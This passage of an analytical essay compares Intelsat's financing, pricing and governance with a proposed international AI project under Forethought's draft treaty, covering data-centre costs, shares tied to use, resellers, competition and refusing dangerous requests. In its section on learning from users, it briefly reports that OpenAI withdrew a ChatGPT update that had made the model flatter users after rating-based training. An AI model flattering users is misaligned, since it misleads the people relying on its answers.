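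| 4 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The members recover two thirds of their capital in two years, but first-year charges are more than twice those on the ten-year schedule. Customers may refuse to pay that much if they can buy something similar elsewhere. With the same model and a 13-fold fall in price, the members would have to earn about $43 billion in the first year, which is more than the cost of the data centre.

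### Shares tied to use

Intelsat's yearly adjustment of investment shares would create another problem. Suppose the smallest member's share of use rises from 20 to 25 per cent after the first year. The data centre's book value on the ten-year schedule is then $34.2 billion, so this member owes the others $1.7 billion for the extra 5 per cent. But with updated models, the data centre will earn only $12.6 billion after running costs over the rest of its life, and 5 per cent of that is $0.6 billion.

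The member whose use grew fastest would therefore pay almost three times what it could get back. Intelsat also added unpaid return to the valuation, so the less the data centre earned, the more growing members would owe. They would have good reason to buy AI elsewhere and keep their measured use low.

Measuring use in money would also distort the shares. If prices fall 13-fold a year, or 47 per cent a quarter, a member that runs a million tasks at $1 each in one quarter pays $1 million, while a member that runs the same tasks in the next quarter pays $530,000. Measured by charges over those six months, the first member accounts for 65 per cent of their combined use. An AI project would need to measure computing time instead, reset shares more often and write off its equipment within a few years.

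### A capped return

Intelsat's members earned a target return but no further profit. Under the same rule, an AI project's members would gain little from a breakthrough but would bear the loss when their equipment became obsolete. They would probably ask for a large allowance for risk in the target return. In the example, every 5 percentage points added to the return would add $1.9 billion to the first year's charges.

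A capped return also conflicts with Forethought's plan to share profits with members and with outside countries that respect its limit on training. Charges that covered only costs and a normal return would leave little extra profit to share. Customers would benefit through lower prices instead, so the countries that used AI most would gain most.

The cap would matter more if the project sold mainly to non-members. If non-members accounted for 40 per cent of use in the example, they would pay $2.3 billion of the $5.7 billion return in the first year. Doubling the rate of return would bring the members another $2.3 billion from non-members. Private competitors would limit how far the members could raise the rate.

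### Could members pay without borrowing?

At the end of 1993, Intelsat's equity and outstanding commitments totalled $3.4 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of this one data centre. Large AI companies need many data centres. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion, about the cost of building 21 one-gigawatt data centres.

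Revenue is growing too, but it is still much smaller than these commitments. OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year and $16.3 billion in the first six, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, so its third-quarter revenue was $16.9 billion. At their third-quarter rates, the two companies together would need more than seven years to take in $800 billion.

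Revenue can also fall short of projections. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Under Intelsat's rules, an AI project's members would have to cover such a shortfall.

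Private companies rely heavily on outside money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, but concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of AI computing. This conclusion is less reassuring for a project that could borrow only in exceptional circumstances.

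Governments could afford one data centre. A member with a 2 per cent share would pay $760 million, and one with Intelsat's minimum share would pay $19 million. Repeated calls for capital would be much harder to meet. If the project's spending grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has, the member with 2 per cent would owe $3 billion in the second year and $12.2 billion in the third. Some of Inmarsat's Signatories refused to finance satellite phones that cost far less. Many governments would also have to borrow to pay their share, so banning the project from borrowing would only move the debt to its members.

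Members could also contribute goods and services, which Forethought's draft treaty accepts as well as money. South Korea, one of the proposed founding members, produces much of the fast memory that accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components. Forethought also suggests that governments commit to buying chips years in advance, build power plants and relax planning rules for data centres. But members would have to agree what each contribution was worth, which would be harder than pricing a share in Intelsat from its accounts.

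The project could rent computing power, just as Inmarsat leased its first satellites. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If the project rented, the supplier would be left with the chips when they became outdated. But renting would be hard to combine with Forethought's plan to let every founding government shut down the data centres, and a supplier that could withdraw at 90 days' notice would have a lot of power over the project.

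Members could probably pay for a few data centres from their own budgets, but they would probably need to borrow or bring in outside shareholders to finance the trillion-dollar training run that Forethought expects. Forethought's plan already allows for outside shareholders.

### One price for every country

Intelsat's quiet routes cost more per circuit than its busy ones, but a request to an AI model costs about the same to answer wherever it comes from, apart from the internet connection. An AI project would therefore not need countries with heavy use to subsidize those with light use, and a rival could not undercut it by serving only the cheapest places.

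With a single price per token, speakers of some languages would pay more than English speakers for the same work, because models split the same text into more tokens in those languages. Large customers might also pay less elsewhere. Zhu notes that bulk discounts and private contracts can bring the actual price below the published one. A project with a single public price would find such offers hard to match.

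The members would also have to decide who gets served when capacity runs out. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if they all wanted an agent at the same moment, there would be one for every 7 to 36 of them. The project could reserve capacity in proportion to investment or guarantee each country a minimum. Either choice is compatible with equal pricing, but poor countries would get much less if capacity depended on investment.

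### National resellers

AI companies already sell through other companies. 杨 reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in November 2026 that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud service had held it back. She had learned the value of selling through outside cloud companies from Anthropic's success, and she expected such sales to help OpenAI considerably in 2027.

Her experience supports allowing resale, but not giving one reseller exclusive rights in each country. If an AI project sold through a single ministry or company in each country, that body could add a large markup, as a Signatory could. Customers could avoid the markup by buying from a private AI company, unless the government blocked it.

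Long contracts like COMSAT's would be riskier for AI customers than they were for satellite customers. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, a customer that agreed to a fixed price could be paying about 13 times the cheapest available price a year later. The project could avoid this by requiring resellers to pass on every price cut immediately and by letting customers buy directly from it.

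### Learning from users

An AI developer can study what people ask, which answers they accept or correct, and where a model fails, whereas Intelsat learned little about callers beyond the number of circuits each country rented.

Companies publish little about how much this improves their models. One of the clearer results comes from Cursor, whose software suggests code to programmers as they type. In September 2025 the company reported that a new version of its model, trained on which suggestions programmers accepted, made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The task was narrow, and whether a programmer accepted a suggestion was an unusually clear sign of success.

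User ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI said the update had used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Developers need to see how models perform outside standard tests. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them led its index of benchmark results. Epoch AI learned this from its own tasks, without data from millions of users. An AI project could ask hospitals, schools or government offices in member countries to set similar tests.

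If a national body resold access to a model that stayed on the project's computers, every request would still pass through the project. What the project could learn from those requests would depend on the contract and privacy law.

| Information | Would the project get it? |
|---|---|
| Amount and type of use | Yes, because it needs this for billing |
| Questions and answers | They reach its computers, but it might not be allowed to keep or study them |
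| Ratings and complaints | Only if the reseller passed them on |
| Whether an answer worked in practice | Rarely, unless customers agreed to report it |

Anthropic already limits which customers' conversations it trains on. Since August 2025 it has trained on the conversations of individual customers who allow it. This policy does not cover business customers or people who use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Anthropic has still grown quickly, so training on every customer's conversations is probably useful but not essential.

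Governments might insist on even stricter limits. Other countries might not want a project run by the United States to store their officials' questions. A national reseller could remove names and secrets before passing anything on to the project. It could also report mistakes the model makes in local languages or about local laws, which a distant developer might miss. Telephone administrations had little reason to do similar work for Intelsat, so the project would have to pay resellers for it or make it a condition of resale.

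### Private labs and open models

The project would face strong competition from the start. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been winning customers with new models and aggressive price cuts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also limit what the project could charge. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the most advanced models. It concluded that a company whose models did not improve would struggle to keep an advantage.

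Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers open models less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies are also making each level of performance cheaper. That may reassure those companies, but it would not help a project that relied on one model to repay its costs for years, because its customers could leave for a free model or a cheaper private one.

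The training limit in Forethought's draft treaty would restrict competition. As written, it is stronger than Intelsat's duty to consult, which could not legally stop a rival. But Intelsat's members could use their control of licences and telephone networks against a rival that already existed. A limit on training would leave existing models on sale, and nobody could recall open models that people had already downloaded.

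Developers could also keep improving models below the limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the limit two years from now would match one trained today with nine times as much computing. The draft lets the project change the limit, but lowering it would affect more companies and require more inspectors.

The approval process would recreate a conflict of interest that Intelsat had. A company that wanted to exceed the limit would have to ask its largest competitor for permission. The draft requires a safety test, checking that the new model could not do much to automate AI research, but the members who judged the request would own a business that gained from refusing it. An independent safety agency would be better placed to decide.

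If the ban worked, customers who wanted the newest models would have no other supplier. They would therefore need equal prices and a capped return more than Intelsat's customers did in the 1990s, when many could use cables or other satellites instead. Forethought itself says that concentrating AI development in one project would probably reduce innovation.

### Refusing dangerous uses

Intelsat could offer access to all nations because it did not need to know what callers said. An AI project would have to look at what users ask. The same question about a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

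Under Forethought's draft, a safe model must not be able to help anyone carry out catastrophic plans, such as making a new biological weapon. The project could apply that rule and still treat countries equally by refusing the same request from everyone. But the draft would also limit access by country. Outside countries in good standing could use only the models that the project chose to open up, and other outside countries could use none. A hospital could lose access because of its government's decisions, which is much further from the principle of 1964 than refusing to help with a weapon.

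Some AI models have abilities that are too dangerous to sell to anyone who asks but useful enough that some organizations should have them. Anthropic handles this by giving chosen organizations access to a model called Mythos through a programme called Glasswing. In June 2026 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A company can choose its partners this way, but an organization that promised equal access would have to justify to most of the world's governments why it had excluded their power stations.

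Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without the same safeguards. A refusal might therefore delay misuse by only a few months, unless other developers refused too.

National resellers could help check customers. Intelsat held each Signatory responsible for ensuring that the earth stations it put forward followed the rules. An AI project could likewise make each national body confirm who its customers were and answer for violations, while the project decided which requests its models would refuse. The national body would know local companies and universities better than an office abroad could. But it might be lenient with its own government's military or spies, so the project would still have to examine some requests itself, including ones that a member wanted to keep secret.
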